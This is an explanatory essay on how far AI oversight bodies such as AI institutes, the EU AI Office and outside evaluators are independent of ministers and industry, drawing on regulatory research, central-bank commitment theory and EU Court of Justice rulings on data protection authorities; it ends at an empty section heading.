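# Legal independence of AI oversight bodies from ministers and from industry

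## What does it mean for an AI oversight body to be independent?

In April 2026 the US government hired a director for its AI testing centre and fired him within days. The centre later stopped publishing its results, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

An AI oversight body is a public or private organisation whose task is to test, supervise or restrain the companies that develop AI. It is independent to the extent that it makes its own decisions, without direction from ministers (here including presidents and heads of department) or from the companies it oversees. People use the word "independent" loosely. In one sentence, ABC News calls the US centre "an independent division of the Commerce Department" and reports, citing two former officials, that its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House.

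### Four kinds of oversight body

Several governments have set up AI institutes, which test advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Britain has the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart is the centre that lost its director, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). These institutes can run tests, advise ministers and, where ministers allow it, publish, but most cannot order a company to do anything. The American arrangement dates from the Biden administration, when the leading companies agreed to share details of their models with the centre and to follow official testing guidelines. The arrangement is voluntary, so the companies can withdraw from it.

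Regulators get their powers from statute, which also limits them. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, authority over companies that supply general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks. From 2 August 2026, as Christoph explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), the Office can demand documents and evaluate a model directly, down to its source code. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It may also "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, and can fine a provider that does not comply. But it can ask for measures to reduce a risk, for example, only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about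 a systemic risk at EU level. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce EU product rules, handle much of the rest of the Act.

Some AI companies have a board, a trust or a safety committee to restrain them from within. The company's charter determines what such a body can order, and its authority does not extend to rival companies. A full board of directors can normally dismiss the chief executive and refuse to approve a release, which is more than most AI institutes can do. An advisory committee can only make recommendations.

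Outside evaluators are organisations separate from the developer that test its models or review its safety practices, usually by agreement with it. They cannot order the developer to do anything. The contract determines what they can see and publish, and their strongest tools are making a public statement and refusing to take part. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still "rely entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on vendors that the companies select. "Entirely" is an overstatement, because government institutes also run tests, but outside evaluators are usually selected by the companies they evaluate.

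### Independence from whom?

An AI oversight body can be independent of ministers or of industry without being independent of both. For example, a testing unit inside a ministry might be funded by taxes and staffed by civil servants who neither came from AI companies nor expect to join one. Developers would have no hold over the unit, but the minister could tell it to shelve a report. A private evaluator might instead be paid by the developers whose models it tests. No minister could dismiss its director or edit its findings, but a developer who disliked the findings could hire a different evaluator next time.

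Research on regulators in other industries treats independence from politicians and independence from industry separately. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, use one set of indicators for politicians and another for regulated firms. Both sets include how often staff move between the regulator and the other group, and how often the two are in contact. The results can differ for the same agencies. Thatcher, in *Regulation after delegation*, found that European regulators were well insulated from elected politicians in their tenure and in the party politics of appointments, but that the evidence on their relations with business was more mixed.

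Gilardi and Maggetti suggest that dependence on politicians limits dependence on industry, because an agency "cannot be a servant of two masters". An agency that depends heavily on politicians should therefore be fairly free of industry. This reasoning assumes that politicians and industry want different things. If a minister wants what the industry wants, the industry can influence the body through the minister, and the body can lack both kinds of independence. In the United States, for example, ABC News reports that critics of the White House arrangement worry that political control could lead CAISSI to alter or mute its findings in deference to the technology companies.

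Who chooses the overseer matters a great deal in the industry direction. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, drew on auditing in nine high-risk industries, among them aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, and sorted auditors into four types:

- public bodies, which answer to public scrutiny;
- private auditors whom a public body appoints, and who have a reason to do good work if they want the next appointment;
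- auditors whom the company under audit selects, and who have a reason to be lenient for the same purpose;
- internal auditors, who have inside access and ready resources but serve private interests.

These types are idealised. Stein and colleagues warn that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest in practice, for example because they also sell consulting services.

### Independence on paper and in practice

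Formal independence is the protection from outside direction that a body has in a statute, charter or contract. Actual independence is how far it decides without such direction in practice. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, define independence from politicians as the degree to which an agency takes its day-to-day decisions without politicians' threats or inducements and without considering their preferences. The last condition is demanding. If a testing body softens a report because its head guesses what the minister would like, it has lost some independence by this definition, even if no minister has ever contacted it.

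Formal independence is set out in law, but actual independence is harder to observe, so researchers look for signs such as early departures of agency heads, partisan appointments and outside influence on the budget. These signs are ambiguous, since a head who stays for many years may be safe from ministers or may simply please them. Hanretty and Koop favour the first explanation. Their example is fair but covers only one person, Sir Gordon Borrie, who ran Britain's Office of Fair Trading for sixteen years, much of that time under Conservative governments, and later sat in the House of Lords for Labour.

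A regulator's independence in practice can differ widely from its independence in law. In Gilardi and Maggetti's scores for 16 European regulators, formal independence accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in actual independence from politicians. The German financial regulator and the Swedish competition authority appeared more independent in practice than on paper. The Swedish financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator had strong legal protection but much less actual independence. With only 16 cases, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect of law, and Hanretty and Koop did find one in a study of 87 agencies. But the exceptions indicate that a body's statute is not enough to show how independent it is in practice.

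An arm's-length body, a public body that a government keeps organisationally separate from its ministries, is not necessarily independent. OECD staff argue in *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence* (The Regulatory Review, 2016) that a regulator inside a ministry can be more independent than one in a separate body. They describe "pinch points" at which undue influence enters, and they think the danger grows when several coincide, as when an election, a rise in oil prices and a change at the top of the energy regulator happen at the same time.

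### Eight points of control

A minister or a company can steer an oversight body in eight main ways, and lawmakers have had decades to devise protections against most of them. Two existing models supply much of the detail. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires national privacy authorities to act with "complete independence", and their members may "neither seek nor take instructions from anybody" (GDPR.eu, *Art. 52 GDPR Independence*). Members' terms normally last at least four years, and a government can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or because they no longer meet the conditions of the job (*CHAPTER VI*, on the website of Luxembourg's privacy authority, CNPD). Each authority also chooses its own staff and has a public, separately identified budget, according to the law firm Bird & Bird.

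The other model comes from state audit offices, which check how governments spend public money. Their international association, INTOSAI, adopted a common standard in 2007, now published as the *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019) (an SAI is a supreme audit institution). The declaration adds unrestricted access to documents, freedom to decide what audit reports contain and when to publish them, and a right to appeal directly to the legislature if funding is insufficient. INTOSAI describes these provisions as an ideal and admits that no audit office meets all of them.

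| Point of control | How a minister or company can use it | Usual legal protection |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Choose a head, board member or evaluator who already agrees | An open procedure that involves parliament or an independent panel; a ban on conflicting jobs |
| Removal | Dismiss the head, or let the head know that dismissal is possible | A fixed term, with dismissal only for cause, such as serious misconduct |
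| Instructions | Order the body to drop a test, open a case or change a finding | A rule that members neither seek nor accept instructions |
| Money | Cut, delay or threaten the budget after an unwelcome decision | A multi-year budget or a compulsory levy on the industry; a right of appeal to the legislature |
| Staffing | Freeze hiring, send in loyal officials, or lure specialists away with better pay | The body's right to choose and direct its own staff; limits on moves to and from regulated firms |
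| Access to information | Withhold a model or documents, or share them only on conditions | A legal right to demand both, with fines for refusal |
| Publication | Block, delay or edit a report | A duty to report at set intervals, and freedom over content and timing |
| Reorganisation | Rename, merge or abolish the body, or move its tasks elsewhere | A founding statute that only the legislature can change |

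Funding that makes an oversight body more independent of ministers can make it less independent of industry. Gilardi's index of formal independence, which Hanretty and Koop adapted, scores an agency higher when its funds come from fees on the regulated industry than when they come from government grants. That makes sense if the only concern is independence from ministers. Whether the fees make the agency dependent on industry depends on who can withhold them. A firm gains little influence over a body by paying a levy required by statute, but a developer that chooses to pay an evaluator, contract by contract, gains considerable influence over it.

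Reorganisation is easy to overlook because it tends to come years after the debate over the founding law has ended. Rangoni and Thatcher (2022), in *National de-delegation in multi-level settings*, describe how national politicians in Europe created independent regulators with significant powers and then began to politicise them as institutions. The US centre began as the AI Safety Institute and has since been renamed twice, losing the word "safety" the first time.

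The eight rows carry different weight in the statutes. Hanretty and Koop estimated how well each type of legal clause separates agencies with strong formal independence from those with weak. A rule on whether the head may hold another public office scored 1.52, and a rule on whether the head serves a fixed term scored 1.16. The rules on dismissal scored 0.58, and those on the source of funds and on personnel policy scored only 0.13 each. These figures are based on agencies in Europe and the rest of the world, and they describe which clauses tend to appear together in law. They do not show which clause would stop a determined minister, and a body can still lose its independence through a weakness in one row when the other seven are sound.

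### Independence and power

Gilardi's original index also counts an agency's powers to make rules, monitor firms and punish them as part of its formal independence. Gilardi and Maggetti hold that an institution governs itself only if it can turn its own preferences into authoritative action, and a body whose findings bind nobody can do little of that. Hanretty and Koop instead treat the scope of an agency's powers as separate from its independence. Stein and colleagues similarly list an auditor's independence separately from its resources, competence and access to evidence.

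For AI, it is better to treat independence and power separately, because so many oversight bodies have one without the other. A university group that studies AI models with its own money is independent but weak. It can say anything about any developer, but it cannot obtain a model before release, see the developer's internal tests, or stop the release, whatever it finds. The EU AI Office is closer to the reverse. It can compel disclosure and its decisions can cost a company billions, yet it is part of the European Commission, itself a political executive.

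An oversight body also needs enough staff to use its legal powers. Christoph describes the AI Office as significantly under-resourced for its mandate and cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The IMF (2023) similarly argues that a broad mandate is of little use to an audit office without the money to carry it out.

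Access to information affects both an oversight body's powers and its independence. A body that can demand a model can test it properly. Without that power, it has to stay on good terms with the company that lends it models, and may hesitate to write a harsh report if it hopes to see the company's next model.

Gilardi and Maggetti conclude from the case of Britain's Financial Services Authority that independence is not enough to prevent regulatory failure. The authority had more than 2,500 staff, important regulatory powers, and independence both in law and in fact, but critics blamed its "light-touch" approach for its failure to prevent the 2008 financial crisis. By the time Gilardi and Maggetti wrote, the British government was already planning to break the authority up and divide its work among several new and existing agencies.

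## Why take oversight away from ministers, and when should they keep it?

The Financial Services Authority failed despite its independence. Independence also reduces democratic accountability, because voters can remove a minister but not a regulator. A government therefore needs a good reason to give up control. Economists developed the most precise argument for doing so in the 1970s and 1980s, for central banks. They found that even a well-meaning government can do better by giving up the power to change its mind.

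### The promise a government will not keep

Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gives the example of a floodplain where nobody ought to build. The government announces that it will not build dams there. Builders expect the government to protect the houses once they stand, so they build, and the government then builds the dams. The government may have meant what it said, but its best policy changed once the houses existed. The background paper for the two economists' Nobel Prize (2004) describes this as a problem of time consistency that arises in many policy decisions, including those on taxes and money.

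Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, developed the idea into a model of inflation. They wrote it in terms of unemployment, but the logic is easier to follow with output. Let π be inflation, πᵉ the inflation people expect when they settle wages and prices, y output, and y* the level of output when nobody is surprised. The government wants to make this loss as small as possible:

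L = π² + λ(y − y* − k)²

The number k is how far above y* the government would like output to be. That wish is reasonable, because taxes and benefits tend to hold employment below its efficient level. The weight λ is how much the government cares about output compared with inflation. Output responds only to surprises:

y = y* + b(π − πᵉ)

Here b is the extra output that one point of unexpected inflation buys. Once people have formed their expectations, the government takes πᵉ as given and chooses π. Putting the second equation into the first and setting the derivative with respect to π to zero gives:

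π + λb[b(π − πᵉ) − k] = 0

But people know that the government will make this calculation, so they expect the inflation it will choose. With πᵉ = π the surprise disappears, which leaves:

π = λbk

If λ = 0.5, b = 1 and k = 4, inflation is 0.5 × 1 × 4 = 2 per cent. Everyone expected 2 per cent, so output stays at y*. The government's loss is 12, against 8 if people had expected zero inflation and got it. Promising zero inflation does not help by itself, because people can work out that if they believed the promise, the government would do best to break it. Inflation of about 1.3 per cent would then cut its loss to about 5.3.

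One remedy, proposed in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985), is to give the decision to an official who dislikes inflation more than society does. An official with λ = 0.1 chooses inflation of 0.1 × 1 × 4 = 0.4 per cent. Measured by society's λ of 0.5, the loss falls from 12 to about 8.2, which is most of the reduction a perfectly binding promise would achieve. The remedy works only if the government cannot overrule or dismiss the official when a little inflation starts to look attractive.

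Rogoff also identified a drawback, which is that an official who is more averse to inflation does less to protect output from shocks. Suppose an oil shock arrives after people have set wages, and would cut output by 3 points without any response. A government with λ = 0.5 lets inflation rise by an extra point, which limits the fall in output to 2 points. The official with λ = 0.1 allows only about 0.3 of a point of extra inflation, and output falls by 2.7 points. Rogoff concluded that the ideal official puts a large but finite weight on inflation. Rogoff (2021) later complained that central banks' "inflation-targeting evangelism" had left them too little flexibility for events outside the usual range.

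A government may not need an independent official if it values its reputation enough. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon modelled a policymaker who faces the same public year after year and holds back for fear of losing its trust. The result lies between the broken promise and the ideal rule, and it moves towards the broken promise when the policymaker cares little about the future, as may well be true of a minister a few months from an election.

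### How well the argument fits AI

Kydland, Prescott, Barro, Gordon and Rogoff were not writing about AI, so applying their argument to it is an inference. It would run roughly as follows. A government announces that no advanced model will reach the market without passing strict tests. A company builds data centres and trains a model at great expense, and the model narrowly fails. Jobs and tax revenue now depend on the model, while the benefit of blocking it is uncertain and mostly invisible, so the minister grants an exemption. If the company expected the exemption, it had less reason to make the model pass. An official with a safety mandate, whom the minister could not dismiss, would be harder to persuade to grant one.

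The floodplain is a closer parallel to AI than inflation is, because in both cases the investment itself changes what the government wants. Bank regulation is closer still. *Time Consistency*, on the economics blog Money and Banking, includes bank safety rules among its examples of the problem. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, writes in *Unelected Power* that it "might suit politicians to allow exuberance in asset markets" because a boom cheers voters up and makes credit easier to get (quoted in Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*). An AI boom offers politicians similar rewards.

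On 6 December 2026 the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release. According to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, he feared that Britain would lose access to the most advanced models. This shows the pressure on ministers, although Reynolds was refusing to make a commitment rather than abandoning one. Developers could still withhold their models from Britain if an independent regulator ordered the tests instead of a minister, but the regulator would be less swayed by that threat. That would help if developers complied because they knew the regulator would not give way, and it would backfire if they withheld their models.

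The analogy with central banks is weakest over the target. Inflation is a single number that anyone can look up. For AI, *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), reports continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes British ministers struggling to agree on which risks the rules should address. As Tucker (2020) writes in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, "committing to something vague or indeterminate is hardly commitment at all". An official told to "keep AI safe" could pursue almost any private idea of safety, and nobody could show that the official had failed.

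Mistakes in AI oversight may also stay hidden for much longer than mistakes in monetary policy. Overly loose monetary policy shows up in prices fairly soon, but a model that should have failed its tests might do no visible harm for years. *Both eyes open* (2023), a theoretical study of how to design incentives for private regulators in a market for AI regulation, holds that governments will probably know little about new capabilities and their risks until the technology is entrenched, and that by then it will be very hard to influence who controls the market. This delay strengthens the case against ministers, because voters cannot punish a lax minister in time, but it also weakens the case for an independent body, because nobody can tell in time whether the body is doing its job well.

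A minister who passes a strict AI safety rule and then weakens it might leave the public less safe than one who never legislated. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general-purpose system and another that adapts it for a particular use. Minimum safety standards can leave both companies better off and make the product safer, because each company can rely on the other to do its share. But if the minimum is too low, the first company may cut its safety spending until the product barely complies, leaving it less safe than it would have been with no rule. The model covers commitments between companies, so the conclusion about ministers depends on the result carrying over to governments.

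### Expertise and conflicts of interest

In *Unelected Power*, a lecture on his book of the same name, Tucker (2018) puts credible commitment at the centre of the case for independent agencies. He cites the political scientist Giandomenico Majone, who made a similar argument about regulators in the 1990s. The more familiar reason is expertise. Few ministers could judge for themselves whether a test of a model's ability to help with a cyberattack was any good.

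Tucker considers expertise necessary but not sufficient for taking decisions away from ministers, because experts can advise in public and leave the decision to a politician. This objection is strong, and AI institutes are supposed to work this way now. Expertise justifies hiring capable testers and letting them speak, but not giving them the power to overrule anyone.

A better reason is that governments have interests of their own in AI. In monetary policy, Tucker argues that elected ministers are the last people who should control the creation of money, because they could use it to pay the government's debts without asking the legislature for taxes. It is again an inference to extend this to AI, but a government that buys AI for its offices and armed forces, or competes for AI investment, has a stake in the result when it judges whether a model is safe. Examples of governments mixing these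 roles are easy to find. In one letter to a Commons committee, Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, promoted a "bold new AI blueprint to accelerate growth" and enclosed the International AI Safety Report.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that the British government had concentrated on AI's benefits for growth, although it had taken important steps on some risks, especially to national security. In a House of Lords debate in June, which Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces, one peer attributed Britain's hesitation over AI safety law partly to a fear of slowing growth. This is evidence of a conflict of interest between promoting growth and regulating AI, but it doesn't show that any minister has tried to influence a test result.

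### The case for ministers

In November 2026 a House of Commons committee said that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament" (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Guardrails for growth*, 2026). The committee, which had Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, thought research institutions should inform those decisions but not make them.

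The argument for letting ministers decide how much risk to accept is hard to dismiss. No experiment can establish how large a chance of disaster is worth accepting for faster medical research, or whether a country should accept more fraud for cheaper services. The answers depend on what people value and who will bear the harm, and those people can vote for a government but not for the head of a regulator. The EU Court of Justice rejected a democratic objection to independent data protection authorities, but those authorities apply rules that a legislature has already written. Most countries have no such rules on how much risk from an AI model is acceptable.

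Elections also matter when policy goes wrong. Tucker points out that voters who can throw out a government can separate their anger at it from their view of the political system. They would lack that outlet if an independent AI regulator approved a model that then caused a catastrophe, because they could not vote out the regulator's unelected officials, and ministers could truthfully say that the decision had not been theirs.

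Some of the evidence about AI is secret, and if the public has to trust somebody with it, there is a case for choosing a minister, whom it can vote out. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, on rogue actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons. An independent body normally earns trust by publishing its reasons, which it could not do if they came from intelligence. Bank supervisors already have this problem. They insist that they cannot publish a bank's condition, so legislators cannot assess their work until a bank has failed. Tucker calls the result a "trust us" regime. But the secrecy that protects intelligence sources can also help a minister hide a bad result. Legislators with security clearance could check the work of either a minister or an independent body.

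Emergencies favour ministers more clearly. Suppose a model on public release is helping an attack on hospitals. Within hours, someone has to weigh police work, diplomacy, the cost of a shutdown and the chance of retaliation, and only the head of government directs all the people involved. Tucker concedes that if a disaster takes an agency to the edge of its powers, elected politicians should decide whether to extend them. He also says that an agency should consult elected politicians before doing something that is within its legal powers but that neither legislators nor the public imagined, which he thinks the European Central Bank failed to do. But his full principles, which Money and Banking reprints, also rule out suspending independence during a disaster without a formal and public legal measure. An emergency justifies giving a minister temporary powers, but it is a poor reason for letting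 the minister direct the body the rest of the time.

Finally, an oversight body close to political power may get more done. Critics object to the White House's informal oversight of the American testing centre, CAISSI, but ABC News also reports the view that being close to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. The centre needs money, as its budget of 10 million dollars a year is about an eighth of that of its British counterpart, which is also a government body. A well-funded institute that takes instructions could easily find a larger number of dangerous flaws than a poorly funded independent one, though it might not be allowed to tell anyone about them.

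Ministers sometimes claim more than these arguments support. In September 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that governments, rather than technology companies, should take the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). The Commons committee was also worried about what happens when public and company safety assessments differ. Neither position implies that a minister should have any say in what a test found.

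### Tucker's tests

The useful question is therefore which parts of the job to delegate. Tucker's *Unelected Power* sets conditions for giving a task to an agency that is insulated from day-to-day politics. There should be wide public debate beforehand, and the task should meet seven criteria, here paraphrased from the text in Money and Banking:

1. The legislature can specify the goal.
2. Society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost.
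3. The government has a problem committing itself credibly to a settled policy.
4. There is good reason to expect the agency's tools to work, and experts outside the agency can judge them.
5. The agency will not have to make big choices about society's values or about who gains and who loses, or shift political power materially.
6. The legislature is able to oversee both the agency's conduct and the system as a whole.
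7. Society can give officials enough esteem to keep them loyal to the goal.

These conditions are strict. Tucker thinks, for example, that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received too much independence. Tucker calls it "sensible" to leave a task with politicians when it cannot meet the conditions. When a task could meet them and politicians keep it anyway, society misses out on better policy. Tucker had central banks and financial regulators in mind, so the application to AI that follows is an inference. AI oversight as a whole would fail the conditions, but some parts of it come much closer to meeting them than others.

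An independent agency should not set risk limits. The choice is largely about values, public preferences are unsettled, and an agency cannot be given a clear goal if its job is to choose the goal. The legislature should set the limits, or ministers should set them with its approval, after hearing expert advice in public. Tucker similarly argues that politicians should decide, or at least approve, how severe a shock the banking system must be able to survive. The commitment problem remains, because a minister who can set a limit can also loosen it. Writing the limit into a statute helps, since changing it then takes a public vote in the legislature. Britain has yet to define acceptable harms and risk thresholds, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee puts this first on its list of ten gaps.

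Testing models against a limit does much better. Whether a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack is a question of fact, even if people disagree about how much it matters. A minister who has courted the developer will want a particular answer, which is the commitment problem. It is doubtful whether testing meets the fourth criterion. Universities and outside evaluators can criticise the tests, but the tests become outdated quickly. Constantin reports that two OpenAI tools beat the British AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test in five hours, and a test that models have already beaten is little help in judging how much more dangerous the next model is. This would be a serious objection if the body could ban products, but for a body that only reports what it measured, it is mainly a reason to publish the methods and the uncertainty. An independent tester without further powers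 takes no decision away from elected politicians, so insulating it does very little harm to democracy.

Of the four tasks, publishing the results has the strongest claim to independence. A minister who promises to publish before seeing the results may be tempted to break that promise afterwards, and publishing a finding does not force anyone to act. Publication also gives legislators the material they need for the sixth criterion. There are good reasons to withhold some details, such as trade secrets, intelligence or instructions that would help an attacker. Tucker's rules for political overrides suggest that the statute should spell out the minister's power to intervene, and that the minister should have to disclose each use of it to the legislature and the public. A minister could then remove a passage from a report but could not conceal the removal. A complete and unexplained halt to publication,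 like the one at CAISSI, would break these rules.

Stopping a release is the hardest case because it has both the worst commitment problem and the largest political consequences. A minister will face the most pressure to give way on the day a major product is due to launch. But a ban can cost one company billions and let its rival take the market, or deprive hospitals and armies of a tool they want. Under Tucker's principles, an agency should not be able to impose ruinous fines, and a permanent ban could amount to one for a small developer.

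Splitting the power would meet most of these objections. An independent body could order a temporary stop when a test shows that a model exceeds a limit set by the legislature. Under Tucker's design rules, a committee would make that decision. Its members would have equal votes and serve long, staggered terms, and no single politician could appoint them. Ministers could lift the stop, but they would have to do so publicly and give reasons that Parliament could debate. If no limit exists because nobody foresaw the danger, the decision would again be about values, so ministers would make it, acting on published advice.

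The override also guards against Rogoff's problem, because officials who answer only for safety might keep a model off the market even when it was the best available defence against an attack already under way. Britain's power to stop a model would also be limited, whoever held it, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside the reach of British law, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges. Its chair, Liam Byrne, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, according to Constantin. A stop order could therefore keep a model from British customers, but not prevent the developer from finishing it or releasing it elsewhere.

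## What do European courts require of an independent regulator?

The EU's Court of Justice has explained what a regulator's independence requires in most detail for data protection authorities, the national regulators that enforce privacy law. The EU's 1995 data protection directive required them to act "with complete independence" but did not define the phrase. Between 2010 and 2014, the European Commission won cases over this requirement against Germany, Austria and Hungary. The Grand Chamber, the large panel that hears the Court's most important cases, decided all three.

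### Germany: the risk is enough

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Germany* (Case C-518/07, 2010) concerned the German authorities that supervised privacy in private companies. All the Länder, Germany's federal states, kept these authorities under "State scrutiny", which allowed the government of a Land, or an office under it, to influence their decisions, or cancel and replace them. Separate federal and regional commissioners supervised public bodies. They answered only to their parliaments and normally took no instructions.

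Germany argued that "complete independence" meant independence from the companies an authority supervises. On this view a regional government was not an outside influence, because it belonged to the same administration as the authority and checked only whether the authority's decisions were lawful.

The Court gave the words "complete independence" their ordinary meaning. An independent public body can act "completely freely, without taking any instructions or being put under any pressure" (paragraph 18). The word "complete" extends this to any outside influence, direct or indirect. The Court also said that the rule is meant to protect the people affected by the authority's decisions, not to give officials a special status (paragraph 25).

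Germany's best argument was that the governments checked only legality. The Court accepted in paragraph 33 that this was their aim, but explained in paragraph 35 why a government might not judge legality objectively. When a private company handles personal data, the government may be an interested party. It may be the company's partner or customer, its tax and police officials may want to use the company's database, or it may want to be lenient with a firm that matters to the regional economy. A government that buys AI systems and tries to attract their developers has similar interests.

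The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions and had joined the case on the Commission's side, made the interested-party argument. The EDPS (2010) welcomed the judgment as relevant to every supervisory authority in the EU and interpreted it to mean that an authority must not be part of government.

In paragraph 36, which became the most influential part of the judgment, the Court held that the "mere risk" of political influence over an authority's decisions is enough to hinder its independence. The Commission therefore did not have to prove that any Land had ever put pressure on an authority, and the Court cited no such episode. The Court gave two reasons. The first was prior compliance, in which an authority adjusts its decisions in advance to suit its political superiors. If a ministry regularly overturns a certain kind of decision, for example, the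 authority may stop making it. The second was that guardians of privacy must remain "above any suspicion of partiality".

Prior compliance is hard to prove, because an authority that guesses the minister's wishes leaves no letter or overturned decision for a court to find. A regulator that the government never overrules may be entirely free or entirely obedient. The Court avoided having to decide which by ruling against the power to interfere, whether or not anyone had used it. The drawback is that this rule also prohibits arrangements that have done no harm, and the judgment contains no evidence of how common prior compliance is. The Court's legal adviser, the Advocate General, had sided with Germany, according to *ECJ declares German data protection supervision unlawful* (2010), a report by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

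### The democratic objection

Germany also argued that the Commission's reading was undemocratic. In a parliamentary democracy, officials take instructions from the government, the government answers to parliament, and parliament answers to voters. Data protection authorities can order a company to erase data or ban it from processing data. Germany said that a body with such powers over citizens and companies needed a minister to check that it used those powers lawfully (paragraph 40).

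In paragraphs 41 to 46, the Court agreed that democracy is a founding principle of EU law and called the absence of any parliamentary influence over the authorities "inconceivable". But it found that parliament can exert this influence without acting through a minister. Parliament or the government may appoint the authority's management. The legislature may define the authority's powers and require it to report to parliament, and the courts can review whether its decisions are lawful. The Court also noted that Germany already had independent administrative bodies of this kind.

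This reply works well for unlawful decisions, which a judge can correct at least as well as a minister can. It is less convincing for lawful choices that voters might dislike, such as which industry to investigate first, because courts rarely interfere with them and parliament sees them only afterwards in a report.

### Austria: freedom from instructions is not enough

Austria's data protection commission, the DSK, had stronger formal protection than the German authorities. By statute, its six members were independent and took no instructions of any kind. In *Commission v Austria* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union called freedom from instructions "an essential condition" of independence, but held that it did not protect the DSK from every outside influence (paragraph 42) and found three faults in the Austrian rules.

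The first concerned the "managing member" who ran the DSK's daily business, a federal official who in practice always came from the Chancellery, the head of government's department. The official's superior could not dictate the outcome of a privacy case, but did assess the official for promotion. The Court considered it "conceivable" that this would lead the official to comply with the superior's wishes in advance (paragraph 51). Austria replied that the DSK itself had chosen this arrangement in its internal rules. The Court held that the link to the ministry compromised the DSK's independence however the official came to the job, and that the state had to pass whatever laws were needed to guarantee that independence.

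The second fault was that the DSK's office was part of the Chancellery, which employed all the office's staff. Austria argued that the staff only carried out the members' decisions. But the Court reasoned that the members would depend heavily on the staff because they worked part-time (paragraph 61). The DSK also supervised the Chancellery, so the staff were helping to supervise their own employer.

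Finally, the Federal Chancellor had a right to information about "all aspects" of the DSK's work at any time. Austria defended this as a link between an autonomous body and parliament. The Court found that the right could expose the DSK to indirect influence because it covered everything and was unconditional (paragraph 63). A narrower right, for example to yearly figures on spending and caseload, might therefore be lawful.

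The Court agreed with Austria on one point, holding that the 1995 directive did not require a separate budget. The DSK could therefore remain under a ministry for accounting purposes, provided that the way it got its staff and equipment left it free to make its own decisions (paragraph 58).

Many public bodies, including government units that test AI, could have the same problem as the managing member. Officials on loan from a ministry who expect to return there have a reason to please it, even if the unit's charter forbids the ministry from giving them instructions.

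### Hungary: a reorganisation cannot cut a term short

András Jóri became Hungary's data protection supervisor in September 2008, for a six-year term. Hungarian law allowed parliament to force a supervisor out only by a two-thirds majority and only on limited grounds, such as a conflict of interest or a long failure to do the job. Hungary then adopted a new constitution, and a transitional provision ended Jóri's term on 31 December 2011, almost three years early. A new authority took over the next day. The president appointed its head for nine years on the prime minister's proposal.

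In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), before the Court of Justice of the European Union, Hungary argued that independence belonged to the institution, not the person in charge. It said that the directive let each country choose the form of its authority and that the new authority took no instructions. Hungary added that Jóri had opposed the new model and had said he would not accept the post.

The Court accepted that Hungary could redesign its authority but ruled that it could not use the redesign to end Jóri's term. If governments could remove supervisors early, supervisors would face that threat throughout their terms, which could lead them to comply with the government's wishes in advance (paragraph 54). A supervisor must therefore be able to serve the full term unless one of the grounds for ending it early already in the law applies. Jóri had not officially resigned, and none of the other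 grounds applied. The new authority had essentially the same tasks as the old supervisor and had taken over the open files, so Hungary should have made transitional arrangements for Jóri to finish the term (paragraph 61). Hungary also could not rely on its constitution to excuse a breach of EU law.

The reasoning protects future supervisors more than it protected Jóri. Hungary had pointed out that it could reinstate him only by dismissing the new head, which would repeat the breach. The Court replied that whether Hungary had broken the law was a separate question from how it should comply. The judgment did not return Jóri to office, and it came less than six months before his original term would have ended.

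The ruling also left a gap, because it held Hungary to its own rules on removal. The 1995 directive set no minimum term and listed no grounds for dismissal, so a government could have given its next supervisor a short term or written loose grounds for dismissal into the law beforehand.

### What the GDPR added

Articles 53 and 54 of the GDPR, which replaced the directive in May 2018, closed most of this gap by setting a minimum term of four years and permitting dismissal on only two grounds. Article 52 turns much of the case law into legislation. Like the 2010 judgment, it bars both direct and indirect outside influence. It also requires an authority's staff to work under the exclusive direction of its members, so an office like the Austrian one would now break an express rule.

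Article 52 requires the authority to have a separate budget, which the Court did not require in the Austrian case. Governments must also provide the staff, premises and technical resources that the authority needs. They may audit its finances if the audit does not affect its independence. The authority's members may not take on other work that is incompatible with their duties, which helps protect them from influence by companies as well as ministers.

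### Is the standard too strict?

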